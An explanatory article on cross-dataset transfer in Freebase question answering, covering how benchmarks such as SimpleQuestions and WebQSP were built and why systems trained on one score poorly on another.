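# Do High Benchmark Scores Show That a Task Is Covered? Cross-Dataset Transfer in Question Answering

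## Knowledge-base questions, the Freebase benchmarks, and how transfer is measured

Knowledge-base question answering is the task of answering questions in ordinary language by looking up facts in a knowledge base (KB), a structured store of facts. Each fact links a subject to an object by a named relation, as in (Barack Obama, place of birth, Honolulu). Researchers measure progress with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions with known answers, split into one part for training systems and another for testing them. Most published scores come from a system trained and tested on the same benchmark. A high score of this kind shows that the system can answer more questions like the ones it was trained on, but it may not show that the system can answer other questions people might ask of the same KB. The most direct check is to test the system on a second benchmark that it never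 trained on.

Researchers have mostly done this on Freebase, a large, collaboratively edited knowledge base whose last version dates from August 2015. Several groups used different methods to build benchmarks on it, so a system can move from one benchmark to another while the underlying facts stay much the same.

### From a question to an answer

A knowledge base (KB) can be pictured as a graph, with entities (people, places, films) as nodes and relations as labelled arrows between them. *Semantic Parsing on Freebase from Question-Answer Pairs* (Berant, Chou and colleagues, 2013) used a copy of Freebase with 41 million entities and 596 million facts. The schema lists the relations and the classes, such as city or theater, to which entities belong. Relations and classes are together called schema items. A relation's name runs from the general to the particular, so music.artist.genre is the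 genre property of artists in the music domain.

*An empirical analysis of existing systems and datasets* (Han, Topić and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "Which country is Albert Bolender from?" Entity linking finds the KB entity that the name refers to. Relation prediction finds the relation the question is about, which means mapping "which country" and "from" to people.person.nationality, although they share no words with that name. The entity and relation together give a logical form, a formal query that a machine can run: (Albert Bolender, people.person.nationality, ?). Running it on Freebase returns United States.

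In practice, both steps produce lists of candidates, and a final step picks the best pair. For the question "What kind of system of government does the United States have?", Berant and colleagues' system found 231 entities that "United States" might refer to and 203 relations that "have" might express.

Answering many questions requires following more than one link. *The Value of Semantic Parse Labeling for Knowledge Base Question Answering* (Yih, Richardson and colleagues, 2016) gives the example "who voiced meg on family guy?" Freebase stores each of the character's appearances as a separate node that links a character, an actor, a series and a type of performance. The query starts at Meg Griffin, follows links to an appearance and then to the actor, and keeps only results where the series is Family Guy and the performance type is voice. Yih and colleagues write this query in SPARQL, a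 standard query language for graph data.

Question structure is the shape of such a query, meaning how many relations and constraints lie between the named entities and the answer. It depends partly on how the knowledge base stores facts. In *Large-scale Simple Question Answering with Memory Networks*, Bordes, Usunier and colleagues (2015) removed the intermediate nodes from Freebase and directly linked the entities those nodes had connected. On WebQuestions, a benchmark described below, this raised the share of questions answerable with a single fact from around 65% to 86%, with no change to the questions themselves.

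### Two ways of making a benchmark

A benchmark builder has to pair questions with facts or queries, and can start from either end.

Bordes and colleagues built SimpleQuestions by first sampling single facts from an extract of Freebase, giving facts with very frequent relations a lower chance of selection. They left out any subject-relation pair with more than ten objects, to avoid requests like "Name a person who is an actor?". Annotators then wrote a question for each fact, with the fact's object as the answer, but could skip facts they knew nothing about.

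The same method works for longer queries. For GraphQuestions, Su, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *On Generating Characteristic-rich Question Sets for QA Evaluation*, had a program generate random graph-shaped queries and discarded those built from entities and relations that rarely appear on the web. Graduate students and crowd workers then worded each of the remaining 500 in several ways. Gu, Sadler and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond I.I.D*, used the method on a larger scale to build GrailQA, a benchmark designed to test three levels of generalization. A graduate student judged whether a real user could reasonably be expected to ask each generated query, which had up to four relations, and 86.5% passed. Students then wrote plain versions, which 6,685 crowd workers paraphrased.

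Berant and colleagues built WebQuestions from Google's search suggestions. They began with "Where was Barack Obama born?", deleted part of it, let Google's suggestion service complete the rest, and repeated this with the completions until they had visited a million questions. Crowd workers received 100,000 of these and answered them using the Freebase page of the entity in the question. The resulting benchmark has 5,810 questions with answers but no Freebase queries. Yih and colleagues later had five annotators who knew Freebase write queries for 4,737 of the questions, which make up WebQSP. The other 1,073 were ambiguous or could not be answered from Freebase, such as "where to watch tv online for free in canada?".

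The starting point leaves its mark on the wording. Someone who writes a question while looking at a fact tends to reuse the name of the relation. Han and colleagues show this with music.artist.genre. In Free917, a set of 917 questions that Qingqing Cai and Alexander Yates published in 2013 and that also starts from Freebase relations, it appears as "What genre of music is B12?". SimpleQuestions has wordings that begin "What type of music". In WebQSP the same relation lies behind "What music did Beethoven compose?", where the word "genre" is missing and "compose" points, if anywhere, to a list of works. (One could fairly argue that a list of works is what the person wanted. The labels in these benchmarks are not always right.)

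An experiment by Berant and colleagues suggests how much the two kinds of question differ for a system. Their system had two ways of proposing relations. One was a lexicon, built from web text, that matches phrases to relations. The other, called bridging, largely ignores the words for the relation and proposes any relation that fits the types of the things already identified in the question. On development questions from Free917, the lexicon alone gave 38.0% accuracy and bridging alone 66.9%. On WebQuestions the lexicon did better, with 30.6% to bridging's 21.2%. Wording is only part of the reason. Berant and colleagues point out that Free917 contains many rare relations, which the lexicon missed but bridging could identify from their types, while WebQuestions concentrates on popular relations that people express in many ways.

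Neither method yields a fair sample of what people want to know. Su and colleagues observe that users have learned what search engines can handle and mostly type simple questions, so search suggestions probably under-represent harder ones. Generated queries over-represent them. Talmor and Berant (2018) combined the methods in *The Web as a Knowledge-base for Answering Complex Questions*. They took WebQSP queries, lengthened them automatically, and had crowd workers reword the machine-written questions, with a bonus for departing from the original phrasing. The resulting dataset, ComplexWebQuestions, contains questions like "Which school that Sir Ernest Rutherford attended has the latest founding date?". Talmor and Berant concede that the distribution of questions is artificial.

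The table gives Gu and colleagues' counts for the five benchmarks, with training and test questions combined. A query template is a logical form with the entities left blank.

| Benchmark | Origin of the questions | Questions | Query templates | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQuestions | Sampled facts, worded by annotators | 108,442 | 2,004 | 2,004 |
| GraphQuestions | Generated queries, worded by students and crowd workers | 5,166 | 500 | 596 |
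| GrailQA | Generated queries, worded by students and crowd workers | 64,331 | 4,969 | 3,720 |
| WebQSP | Google suggestions, labelled with queries by experts | 4,737 | 794 | 661 |
| ComplexWebQuestions | WebQSP queries lengthened by program, reworded by crowd workers | 34,689 | 6,236 | 1,181 |

The number of questions in a benchmark is a poor guide to its breadth. SimpleQuestions has by far the most questions, but over 3,000 of them ask where somebody was born. The natural comparison for relations is Freebase Commons, the part of Freebase considered fit for public use, which has 6,265 of them. Gu and colleagues drew GrailQA from it. GrailQA has 3,720 relations, about three fifths as many as Commons, and WebQSP has 661, about a tenth as many. A perfect score on WebQSP would not show that a system can handle most of Commons, unless skill with one relation carries over to others.

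The denominator of these fractions depends on what one counts. For copies of Freebase from June 2013, Berant and colleagues give 19,000 relations and Su and colleagues give 65,000. Counting all relations equally may also overstate the gap for ordinary users, since a few hundred popular relations probably account for a large part of what people search for.

### What coverage consists of

Besides relations, a system that covers the task has to handle the question structures, wordings and entity names that turn up. A researcher can check each of these four separately.

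Gu and colleagues call a test question zero-shot when its correct query contains at least one schema item, such as a relation, that appears in none of the training queries. Entities do not count as schema items, so a question about an unfamiliar person's birthplace is not zero-shot if the training queries included the birthplace relation. Some systems can choose only among relations seen in training, so they cannot predict a relation that is not among them, however plainly the question is worded.

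A question can have a structure that is missing from the training data even when all its relations appear there. SimpleQuestions has only one-relation questions, and none involve counting or comparing. GrailQA has 44,340 questions with one relation, 16,610 with two, 3,254 with three and 127 with four, and about one in six also needs a function such as "how many" or "the most". Training on SimpleQuestions therefore gives a system no examples of most of these structures.

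Gu and colleagues group questions that share a query template. Both the phrasing and the entities may differ within a group, so the test does not isolate wording, which would require keeping the query fixed and varying only the sentence. They compute two bounds on a system's accuracy, an upper one that counts a whole group as right if the system got any member right, and a lower one that counts it as wrong if the system missed any. The narrower the gap, the less the system depends on a particular phrasing or entity. They also compute the bounds for groups in which only the entities differ. Shu and Yu (2023), in *Distribution Shifts Are Bottlenecks*, use a single number, the standard deviation of a system's scores within each group of paraphrases, averaged over the groups. This number has to be read alongside the score itself, because a system that gets every paraphrase wrong has a standard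 deviation of zero.

The name used for an entity can vary while the rest of the sentence stays the same. People write "Obama" for Barack Obama and "Her Majesty the Queen" for Elizabeth II, and a system may recognize the Trump Tower but not Tune Hotels, a small chain mainly in Malaysia. Gu and colleagues collected such names from web pages and swapped them into GrailQA's questions. To isolate errors that don't come from names, researchers usually give the system the correct entities, known as gold entities.

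Moving a system to another benchmark changes several of these parts at once. Shu and Yu say cross-dataset transfer combines unfamiliar schema items with unfamiliar language, and they consider it harder than either alone. A low score on the new benchmark is therefore evidence that something failed to carry over, but identifying what requires further controls.

### Three metrics

Exact match (EM) is the share of questions for which the system's logical form is equivalent to the correct one. Gu and colleagues compare logical forms as graphs, so two that list the same conditions in a different order still match.

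F1 looks at answers and gives partial credit. If P is the set of answers a system returns for a question and G the set in the answer key, precision is the share of P that is correct, recall is the share of G that the system found, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 |P ∩ G| / (|P| + |G|)

The benchmark score is the average F1 over all questions. Berant and colleagues adopted F1 because their answer keys were sometimes incomplete. They give the example of "What movies does Taylor Lautner play in?", which has 17 answers, although the Freebase page that the crowd workers saw listed only 10. If those 10 were the key, a system that returned all 17 would have a precision of 10/17 and a recall of 1. Its F1 would be 20/27, or about 0.74, whereas all-or-nothing scoring would give it zero.

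Accuracy means different things in different studies. For SimpleQuestions, it is the share of questions for which the system found both the right subject and the right relation, regardless of the answer it returned. Yih and colleagues define it as the share of questions whose whole answer set is exactly right. Their best system had an average F1 of 71.7 and an accuracy of 63.9 on the same test questions, so the choice of metric can change a score by as much as some of the effects under study.

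### Two ways of computing a drop

In this section, s(A,B) is the score of a system trained on benchmark A and tested on benchmark B. An in-benchmark score is s(A,A), and a transfer score is s(A,B) where A and B are different benchmarks. The drop in score can be measured from either s(A,A) or s(B,B), and the two can give different results.

Most papers report s(A,A) − s(A,B), the score of a system trained on A when tested on A minus its score when tested on B. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, call this the source drop and argue that it should be reported alongside the target drop, s(B,B) − s(A,B). The target drop holds the test fixed and changes only the training data, so it measures what the system lost by learning from A instead of B. The source drop changes the test, and a harder test lowers the score even if everything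 the system learned carries over. The two drops differ by s(A,A) − s(B,B), the gap between the in-benchmark scores.

Here is an invented case. Benchmark A consists of tidy questions that annotators wrote from facts, and B of messier ones from search logs.

| | Tested on A | Tested on B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on A | 90 | 55 |
| Trained on B | 62 | 58 |

Going from A to B, the target drop is only 58 − 55 = 3 points, so training on B itself would hardly have helped. The source drop is 90 − 55 = 35 points, but nearly all of it comes from B being hard. Going from B to A, the target drop is 90 − 62 = 28 points, which shows how much the system failed to learn. The source drop is 58 − 62 = −4 points, which wrongly suggests perfect transfer. Averaged over both directions, each measure gives 15.5 points. The two averages always agree when every benchmark is used equally often for training and for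 testing. The measures mislead in single comparisons, which are what most papers report.

Calderon and colleagues measured both drops for more than 14,000 such shifts across seven language tasks and found that a move to harder material often explained a large source drop. Their question-answering data consisted of questions about reading passages, divided by topic, so the finding applies to KB questions only by analogy.

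The target drop has weaknesses too. It requires training data for B, and s(B,B) depends on the size and quality of that data. WebQSP has 3,098 training questions, while SimpleQuestions has 75,910. If a small training set lowers s(B,B), the target drop will understate how much a system has yet to learn. It can also overstate this, because a system trained on B learns the habits of B's annotators, including their mistakes, and gets credit for reproducing them on the test.

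Bordes and colleagues report a real case in which the two drops point in opposite directions. Their system scored 40.1 on WebQuestions after training on WebQuestions, and 46.6 on SimpleQuestions without having trained on it. The source drop suggests that the system did better on the dataset it hadn't trained on, but the subtraction is hardly valid because the WebQuestions figure is an F1 and the SimpleQuestions figure an accuracy. The target drop compares scores on the same test with the same metric. The system scored 61.6 on SimpleQuestions when trained on it, so the target drop is 15 points. Bordes and colleagues concluded that performance on WebQuestions "does not necessarily guarantee high coverage for simple QA".

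Bordes and colleagues also tested a version of their model trained on neither benchmark, only on questions that a program had generated from Freebase facts. All the other versions were trained on these questions too, so this one serves as a baseline. It scored 44.5 on SimpleQuestions. Training on WebQuestions added 2.1 points to that score, while training on SimpleQuestions added 17.1. On WebQuestions, the baseline scored 18.7. Training on SimpleQuestions raised that to 22.7, while training on WebQuestions raised it to 40.1. Bordes and colleagues had tuned every version on WebQuestions validation questions, which if anything should have raised the WebQuestions scores.

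## SimpleQuestions: a nearly solved benchmark tested against three others

The memory networks that Bordes and colleagues published with SimpleQuestions in 2015 answered at most 63.9% of its test questions correctly. In *SimpleQuestions Nearly Solved*, Petrochuk and Zettlemoyer (2018) reached 78.1% with two standard components and argued that ambiguous questions limit any system's score to 83.4%. To test whether single-fact questions in general were also nearly solved, Han and colleagues then ran four systems designed for SimpleQuestions on three other Freebase benchmarks.

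### The ceiling of 83.4%

The annotators of SimpleQuestions wrote each question from a single fact, without knowing which other facts it might fit. For example, "Who wrote Gulliver's Travels?" could be about a book, a television miniseries or either of two films, all of which Freebase lists under that name. A prediction counts as correct only if it matches the subject and relation of the fact the annotator saw.

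To count such cases, Petrochuk and Zettlemoyer replaced the name in each question with a blank, which gave patterns like "who wrote e?". For each pattern, they collected every relation that goes with it in the benchmark. For "who wrote e?", these include book author (132 questions), film writer (67) and film story author (9). They also collected every entity that shares the name in the question. They counted each combination of these entities and relations that exists in Freebase as an equally good reading of the question.

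By this test, 33.9% of the questions have more than one good reading. A system that always picks the most common reading would still get many of them right, so ambiguity alone limits accuracy to 85.2%. A further 1.8% of questions are defective, such as "Which book is written about?", where the labelled subject is California. Subtracting these lowers the limit to 83.4%.

Their own system used one model to mark the words that name the entity and another to sort the remaining words by relation. Its score rose from 78.1% to 91.5% when they accepted any of the equally good readings. They then examined 50 of the remaining errors, excluding defective questions. In 14, the wording supported the system's choice as well as the labelled one. The other 36 were real mistakes. At that rate, real mistakes make up a little under 5% of all test questions. The largest group of them, 16 of the 36, involved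 relations with fewer than ten training examples, so the system was weak on rare relations even within the benchmark.

Other evidence suggested that SimpleQuestions was fairly easy. In *Strong Baselines for Simple Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs*, Mohammed, Shi and Lin (2017) got 74.9% with networks that they described as within reach of a student after an introductory course. A version without neural networks got 67.3%, which was still higher than the original memory networks' score.

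The ceiling applies only to the usual metric, which compares labels. *Simple Question Answering with Subgraph Ranking and Joint-Scoring* (Zhao, Chung and colleagues, 2019) reported 85.44%, but it scored answers instead of labels. For "Arkham House is the publisher behind what novel?", its system chose a different relation from the labelled one but still returned the labelled novel, which counts as correct under its metric and wrong under the usual one. The 85.44% result therefore doesn't refute the ceiling and isn't comparable with 78.1%. Whether a metric compares labels or answers also matters a good deal for transfer scores.

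### Four benchmarks and four systems

Han and colleagues compared SimpleQuestions with WebQSP, Free917 and FreebaseQA. Kelvin Jiang and colleagues had made FreebaseQA in 2019 by matching trivia questions to paths in Freebase. From all four benchmarks, Han and colleagues removed questions that need more than one fact or an extra constraint, such as "What character did Natalie Portman play in Star Wars?". They also removed questions about entities or relations outside the extract of Freebase on which SimpleQuestions is based. What remained should all have the same question structure, so a fall in score between benchmarks has to come mainly from something else. (Some trivia questions that really need a comparison slipped through the filter.)

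The filter removed very few questions from SimpleQuestions, leaving 75,895 for training. FreebaseQA kept 10,427. WebQSP shrank to 1,292 questions for training, 323 for validation and 861 for testing. Free917 had only 347 questions left, and Han and colleagues used them all for testing.

The systems differ mostly in how they choose a relation, and this affects what they can transfer. BuboQA, the system of Mohammed and colleagues, works as follows:

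1. A neural network marks the words in the question that name an entity.
2. The system looks these words up in an index of Freebase names and ranks the matches by how few letters one would have to change to turn one string into the other.
3. Independently, a second network sorts the whole question into one of the relations found in the training data.
4. The system combines the scores of 50 candidate entities and 5 candidate relations, drops pairs for which Freebase has no fact, and picks the best pair left.

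Since the third step is a choice from a fixed list, BuboQA can never pick a relation that is absent from its training data.

HR-BiLSTM (Mo Yu and colleagues, 2017) avoids this limit by using the words in a relation's name, such as "music artist genre", when it converts the relation into a vector. It also converts the question into a vector, then ranks relations by how similar their vectors are to the question's. *Learning Representation Mapping for Relation Detection in Knowledge Base Question Answering* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2019) introduces KBQA-Adapter, which extends HR-BiLSTM with relation vectors learned from the knowledge base and from text, so that a relation without training questions still has a useful vector.

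KEQA, which Xiao Huang and colleagues published in 2019, relies on such vectors more heavily. It starts with vectors for the entities and relations in Freebase, arranged so that a subject's vector plus a relation's vector is close to the object's vector. It predicts a subject vector and a relation vector from the question, adds them to estimate the object's vector, and selects the fact whose vectors are closest to all three.

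Han and colleagues could not find the full code for HR-BiLSTM and had to rebuild part of it. Their version scored 72.3% on SimpleQuestions, compared with the published 78.7%. Both it and KBQA-Adapter use BuboQA's entity linker. BuboQA and KEQA matched their published scores, so the results for these two are easier to trust.

### The scores

The table shows accuracy in percent, using the usual metric for SimpleQuestions. Rows are grouped by test set, so only the training data changes within a group.

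| Tested on | Trained on | BuboQA | HR-BiLSTM | KBQA-Adapter | KEQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | WebQSP | 61.23 | 49.94 | 49.36 | 65.19 |
| WebQSP | SimpleQuestions | 41.79 | 35.27 | 36.32 | 40.40 |
| WebQSP | FreebaseQA | 29.10 | 30.27 | 31.43 | 33.18 |
| SimpleQuestions | SimpleQuestions | 74.81 | 72.30 | 72.01 | 75.35 |
| SimpleQuestions | WebQSP | 16.46 | 33.18 | 35.32 | 38.01 |
| SimpleQuestions | FreebaseQA | 23.77 | 38.55 | 39.19 | 42.97 |
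| FreebaseQA | FreebaseQA | 38.25 | 28.40 | 28.78 | 28.73 |
| FreebaseQA | SimpleQuestions | 20.08 | 17.84 | 18.13 | 14.03 |
| FreebaseQA | WebQSP | 7.94 | 7.61 | 8.37 | 8.90 |
| Free917 | SimpleQuestions | 40.92 | 56.20 | 59.37 | 45.24 |
| Free917 | FreebaseQA | 17.29 | 36.31 | 35.73 | 36.02 |
| Free917 | WebQSP | 12.68 | 29.97 | 29.39 | 32.85 |

A system that had nearly solved SimpleQuestions got about two fifths of the single-fact questions in WebQSP right. The source drop from SimpleQuestions to WebQSP is 33.0 points for BuboQA and 35.0 for KEQA. Part of that drop is because WebQSP is harder. Even when trained on WebQSP, BuboQA scores 13.6 points lower on it, and KEQA 10.2 points lower, than they do on SimpleQuestions with SimpleQuestions training. The rest is the target drop, which is 19.4 points for BuboQA and 24.8 for KEQA. HR-BiLSTM and KBQA-Adapter have target drops of 14.7 and 13.0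 points. The systems trained on SimpleQuestions scored lower by these margins although they had seen almost 60 times as many questions as the systems trained on WebQSP.

The target drops are larger in the reverse direction, at 58.4 points for BuboQA and 37 to 39 for the others. Training set size contributes to these drops, because each one compares a system trained on 1,292 questions with one trained on 75,895.

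Free917 has no training set of its own after the filter, so its target drop can't be calculated. Every system scored 9 to 24 points higher on Free917 when trained on SimpleQuestions than when trained on either alternative. Han and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of the two benchmarks, since questions in both tend to repeat the name of the relation. That would also fit with HR-BiLSTM and KBQA-Adapter leading on Free917, as both systems compare the question with the words in the relation's name. The FreebaseQA results deserve less weight than the others because Han and colleagues judged many of its labels to be wrong.

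### Relations missing from the training data

BuboQA's score of 16.46 on SimpleQuestions is probably low mainly because WebQSP's training questions lack many of the relations it was tested on. Han and colleagues counted 6,862 validation questions in SimpleQuestions, or 63.45%, whose relation never occurs in those training questions, so BuboQA is bound to get them all wrong. If it answered the remaining 36.55% as well as it answers SimpleQuestions after training on SimpleQuestions, it would score about 27. Missing relations would then account for about 47 of the 58 points it lost, and other causes for about 11. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the relations the two benchmarks share are as hard as the others.

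The other three systems can score relations absent from their training data, and they reached 33 to 38. But a system that can score such relations may still score them poorly. Wu and colleagues measured the drop in accuracy by reshuffling SimpleQuestions so that about half the test questions had relations absent from the training data. Given the correct entities, HR-BiLSTM picked the right relation for 93.5% of questions with familiar relations and 33.0% of those with unfamiliar ones. For "who produced recording Twenty One", it chose the familiar relation for the recording's artist instead of the unfamiliar one for its producer.

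This happens because training moves the vector of a familiar relation towards questions about it. An unfamiliar relation appears in training only as a wrong answer, so training only pushes its vector away from questions. KBQA-Adapter leaves the general-purpose vectors unchanged and learns a mapping from them, which raised accuracy on unfamiliar relations to 77.3% and lowered it by about one point on familiar ones.

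The standard SimpleQuestions test barely reveals this weakness. Wu and colleagues counted only 161 of its 21,687 test questions (0.74%) with a relation missing from the training set, so a system could get all of them wrong and lose less than one percentage point.

The adapter helped much less when the training data came from another benchmark. Between WebQSP and SimpleQuestions, KBQA-Adapter beat HR-BiLSTM by only 2.1 points. The two experiments differ in several ways, for example in that Han and colleagues also required the system to find the entity. The amount of training data may matter too. The adapter learns its mapping from relations that have training questions. Wu and colleagues found that it did better with more such relations, and WebQSP has few.

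Missing relations explain very little of the drop from SimpleQuestions to WebQSP. SimpleQuestions' training data lacks the relation for 19 of WebQSP's validation questions (5.90%), while WebQSP's own training data lacks it for 26 (8.07%). The system trained on SimpleQuestions therefore had slightly better relation coverage, but it still did 13 to 25 points worse. One training example of a relation may be too few, so these counts rule out only complete absence as the cause.

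### Why WebQSP is harder even with its own training data

Ambiguous questions do not give WebQSP a lower ceiling than SimpleQuestions. Han and colleagues applied Petrochuk and Zettlemoyer's method to the other benchmarks and found ceilings of 86.85% for WebQSP and 84.16% for FreebaseQA, both slightly higher than the one for SimpleQuestions.

The size of the training set was a more likely explanation. To test this, Han and colleagues reduced SimpleQuestions to the size of WebQSP. They sampled only questions whose relations also occur in WebQSP, kept the share of validation questions with unseen relations at about 8%, as in WebQSP, and repeated the sampling ten times. The scores below are for validation questions.

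| | BuboQA | KEQA |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQuestions, full size | 75.79 | 76.69 |
| SimpleQuestions, cut to WebQSP's size | 73.47 ± 1.69 | 76.27 ± 2.39 |
| WebQSP | 59.32 | 66.15 |

With under 2% of the training data, BuboQA lost 2.3 points and KEQA less than half a point. Both still scored far above their WebQSP results, so the size of WebQSP does not explain why systems do worse on it. The choice of relations does not explain it either, because the sampling also held that roughly constant. The control is less useful for estimating how much the other 74,000 questions improve scores, because the small version has fewer relations to choose from than the full one. This makes the task easier and may hide part of the loss from having less data.

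Han and colleagues had expected relation prediction to cause the difficulty, because WebQSP questions so often avoid the relation's name. To check, they scored the two steps separately, counting entity linking as successful if the right entity was among the 50 candidates and relation prediction as successful if the right relation was among the 5. BuboQA's success rate for entity linking was 90.40% on SimpleQuestions and 78.23% on WebQSP, about 12 points lower. Its rate for relation prediction fell by less than 5 points, from 95.64% to 90.92%.

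Short, common names cause much of the trouble. "Mexico" matches more than 1,000 entities in BuboQA's index, many of them songs and albums, and comparing letters cannot distinguish the country from an album of the same name. If the country is not among the 50 candidates, later steps cannot recover it. Someone who asks Google about Mexico sees no ambiguity in the name. SimpleQuestions, however, draws its subjects from the whole Freebase extract, and most of them presumably have more distinctive names.

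KEQA showed a similar fall in entity linking, from 90.74% to 82.75%, and a larger one in relation prediction, from 94.38% to 84.97%. But the fall in relation prediction partly reflects entity errors. For this measurement, Han and colleagues allowed KEQA only relations attached to one of its candidate entities, so an error in the entity often rules out the right relation.

### What fails to carry over

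The pattern changes when the test stays fixed at WebQSP and the training data switches from WebQSP to SimpleQuestions. BuboQA loses only 2.33 points on entity linking but 12.81 on relation prediction. KEQA loses 8.13 points on entity linking and 17.92 on relation prediction. So names are the main reason WebQSP is hard for BuboQA, but they have little to do with why its SimpleQuestions training transfers badly. Han and colleagues suggest that people write names in much the same way in every benchmark but word relations in many different ways. BuboQA's linker also learns little that could go out of date, since it only marks the name and then compares letters.

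These figures count a step as successful if the right candidate is anywhere on the list, so they do not capture errors in the final choice. Han and colleagues therefore also looked at individual questions. For each system, they took up to 100 WebQSP validation questions that it answered correctly after training on WebQSP but incorrectly after training on SimpleQuestions, and they gave each error one label.

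| Cause of the error | BuboQA | HR-BiLSTM | KBQA-Adapter | KEQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation absent from SimpleQuestions' training data | 8 | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| Wrong entity | 14 | 13 | 12 | 35 |
| Wrong relation | 23 | 23 | 21 | 31 |
| Different but acceptable entity | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Different but acceptable relation | 29 | 27 | 18 | 24 |
| No output | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
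| Total | 83 | 67 | 59 | 100 |

When several labels fit an error, Han and colleagues chose the one highest on their list, which began with absent relations. Absent relations could therefore explain at most 8 of BuboQA's 83 errors. One of the 8 is the question "Who was vice president under Lincoln?", which counts because no SimpleQuestions training question uses the relation between a US president and a vice president.

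In the errors labelled as a wrong relation, the system failed to recognize a relation that occurred in its training data. For example, the systems were trained on questions about the currency of a country but missed "What money is used in England?". Han and colleagues traced these errors mainly to differences in how the two benchmarks paraphrase the same relation. This is the most direct evidence that wording matters by itself, because the two benchmarks share the same question structure and the relation is familiar. Wrong-relation errors make up 23 of BuboQA's 83 errors, so wording of this kind is a substantial part of the problem but well short of all of it.

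KEQA chose a wrong entity far more often than the other systems, often one unrelated to the question. Han and colleagues think this is because it predicts a point in its embedding of Freebase and does not check the spelling of the name. KEQA's method disambiguates better than letter matching when the training data fits the test, as on WebQSP, but it was more fragile when the benchmark changed.

### Acceptable answers that count as errors

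In the largest group of BuboQA's errors, 29 of 83, the system chose a different relation from the labelled one but still reached the correct answer in Freebase. Most of these errors arise because the two datasets label similar questions differently. WebQSP labels "Who is Aidan Davis?" with people.person.profession, while SimpleQuestions often labels "who is" questions with common.topic.notable_types, which records the kind of thing an entity is known as. For many people the two relations have the same value, so a system trained on SimpleQuestions can use the label it learned and find the correct answer, yet its choice is counted as an error.

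These errors make the drop look larger than it is. BuboQA's 29 cases are 9.0% of the 323 validation questions, so accepting them as correct would take about 9 points off its drop of 19.4. The same calculation would take about 8 points off HR-BiLSTM's drop of 14.7 and between 5 and 6 off KBQA-Adapter's drop of 13.0. That would leave real losses of roughly 10, 6 and 7 points. For KEQA, labelling stopped at 100 errors, so the 24 cases account for at least 7 points of its 24.8-point drop.

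This comparison is imperfect because the error counts come from validation questions and the drops from test questions. A fair rescoring would also have to accept different relations from the systems trained on WebQSP, which would raise their scores somewhat too. Even so, a third or more of the measured drop probably comes from two sets of annotators disagreeing about which label to use.

Han and colleagues recommend scoring answers instead of labels, as Zhao and colleagues had done on SimpleQuestions. This would remove most of the problem, but it would also give credit to a system that looks up someone's place of death when the question was about their place of birth, if both are the same city.

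### A retriever that had already learned from web searches

Han and colleagues named pretrained language models, which are trained on large amounts of general text before being applied to a benchmark, as a promising way to make transfer more robust, but they did not test any. Baek, Aji and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Fact Retrieval from Knowledge Graphs without Entity Linking*, later tested one on transfer from WebQSP to SimpleQuestions, the direction that had been so hard for BuboQA. They used versions of both benchmarks adapted to Wikidata, a volunteer-edited knowledge base.

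Their system writes each fact out as text, uses one model to turn the facts and the question into vectors, and retrieves the facts nearest to the question, instead of handling entities and relations in separate steps. A second model then reads the question together with each of the top 100 facts and reorders them. Both models had already been trained to match web search queries to text passages.

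Baek and colleagues measured the mean reciprocal rank, an average in which a question counts 1 if the highest-ranked correct fact is first in the list, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if third, and so on.

| Training on questions about facts | Retriever alone | With reordering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.707 | 0.836 |
| WebQSP | 0.781 | 0.824 |
| SimpleQuestions | 0.790 | 0.899 |

The full system lost 0.075 when WebQSP replaced SimpleQuestions as training data, a far smaller fall than any in the experiments of Han and colleagues. The sizes of the falls can't be compared directly, because the metrics and knowledge bases differ and mean reciprocal rank is more forgiving than accuracy. Training on WebQSP clearly helped the retriever alone on SimpleQuestions. But the full system did slightly better without that training, so its good result on SimpleQuestions comes more from its earlier training on web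 searches than from WebQSP.

### Training on all the benchmarks together

If each benchmark covers only part of the task, an obvious remedy is to train on several at once. Talmor and Berant reported in 2019 that this worked for reading comprehension. Han and colleagues trained each of their four systems on the combined training sets of SimpleQuestions, WebQSP and FreebaseQA. The table shows scores on WebQSP.

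| Training data | BuboQA | HR-BiLSTM | KBQA-Adapter | KEQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | 61.23 | 49.94 | 49.36 | 65.19 |
| WebQSP and FreebaseQA | 62.17 | 48.66 | 47.73 | 64.96 |
| WebQSP and SimpleQuestions | 58.44 | 46.57 | 44.94 | 61.00 |
| All three | 60.65 | 45.05 | 46.33 | 61.35 |
| SimpleQuestions and FreebaseQA | 46.80 | 33.88 | 37.83 | 43.54 |
| SimpleQuestions | 41.79 | 35.27 | 36.32 | 40.40 |

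Training on all three datasets avoided the large transfer losses, and a single system could handle every benchmark about as well as one trained on that benchmark alone. But every system's score on WebQSP fell, by between 0.6 points (BuboQA) and 4.9 points (HR-BiLSTM), and adding SimpleQuestions did more harm than adding FreebaseQA. Scores on SimpleQuestions also fell by about half a point.

Han and colleagues attribute this to ambiguous names, which cause most of the remaining errors on WebQSP. BuboQA's linker compares letters, so it cannot learn from more training questions that "Mexico" usually means the country. KEQA could in principle learn such things, but apparently did not learn them from SimpleQuestions.

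The proportions of the joint training set may have mattered too. WebQSP contributed 1,292 of its 87,614 questions, about 1.5%. Where the benchmarks label the same kind of question differently, as with "who is", most of the examples would have the SimpleQuestions label. Bordes and colleagues had trained on SimpleQuestions and the original WebQuestions together, and scores rose by 0.9 points on WebQuestions and 0.1 on SimpleQuestions. They picked a dataset at random before picking a question from it, so the small benchmark was used as often as the large one. Nobody seems to have repeated Han and colleagues' experiment with that change, and the systems differ in other ways, so this explanation is a guess.

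More varied training data did help a little on a benchmark left out of training. The last two rows of the table show that adding FreebaseQA to SimpleQuestions raised the transfer score on WebQSP by 5.0 points for BuboQA and 3.1 for KEQA, despite FreebaseQA's poor labels, but lowered it by 1.4 points for HR-BiLSTM.

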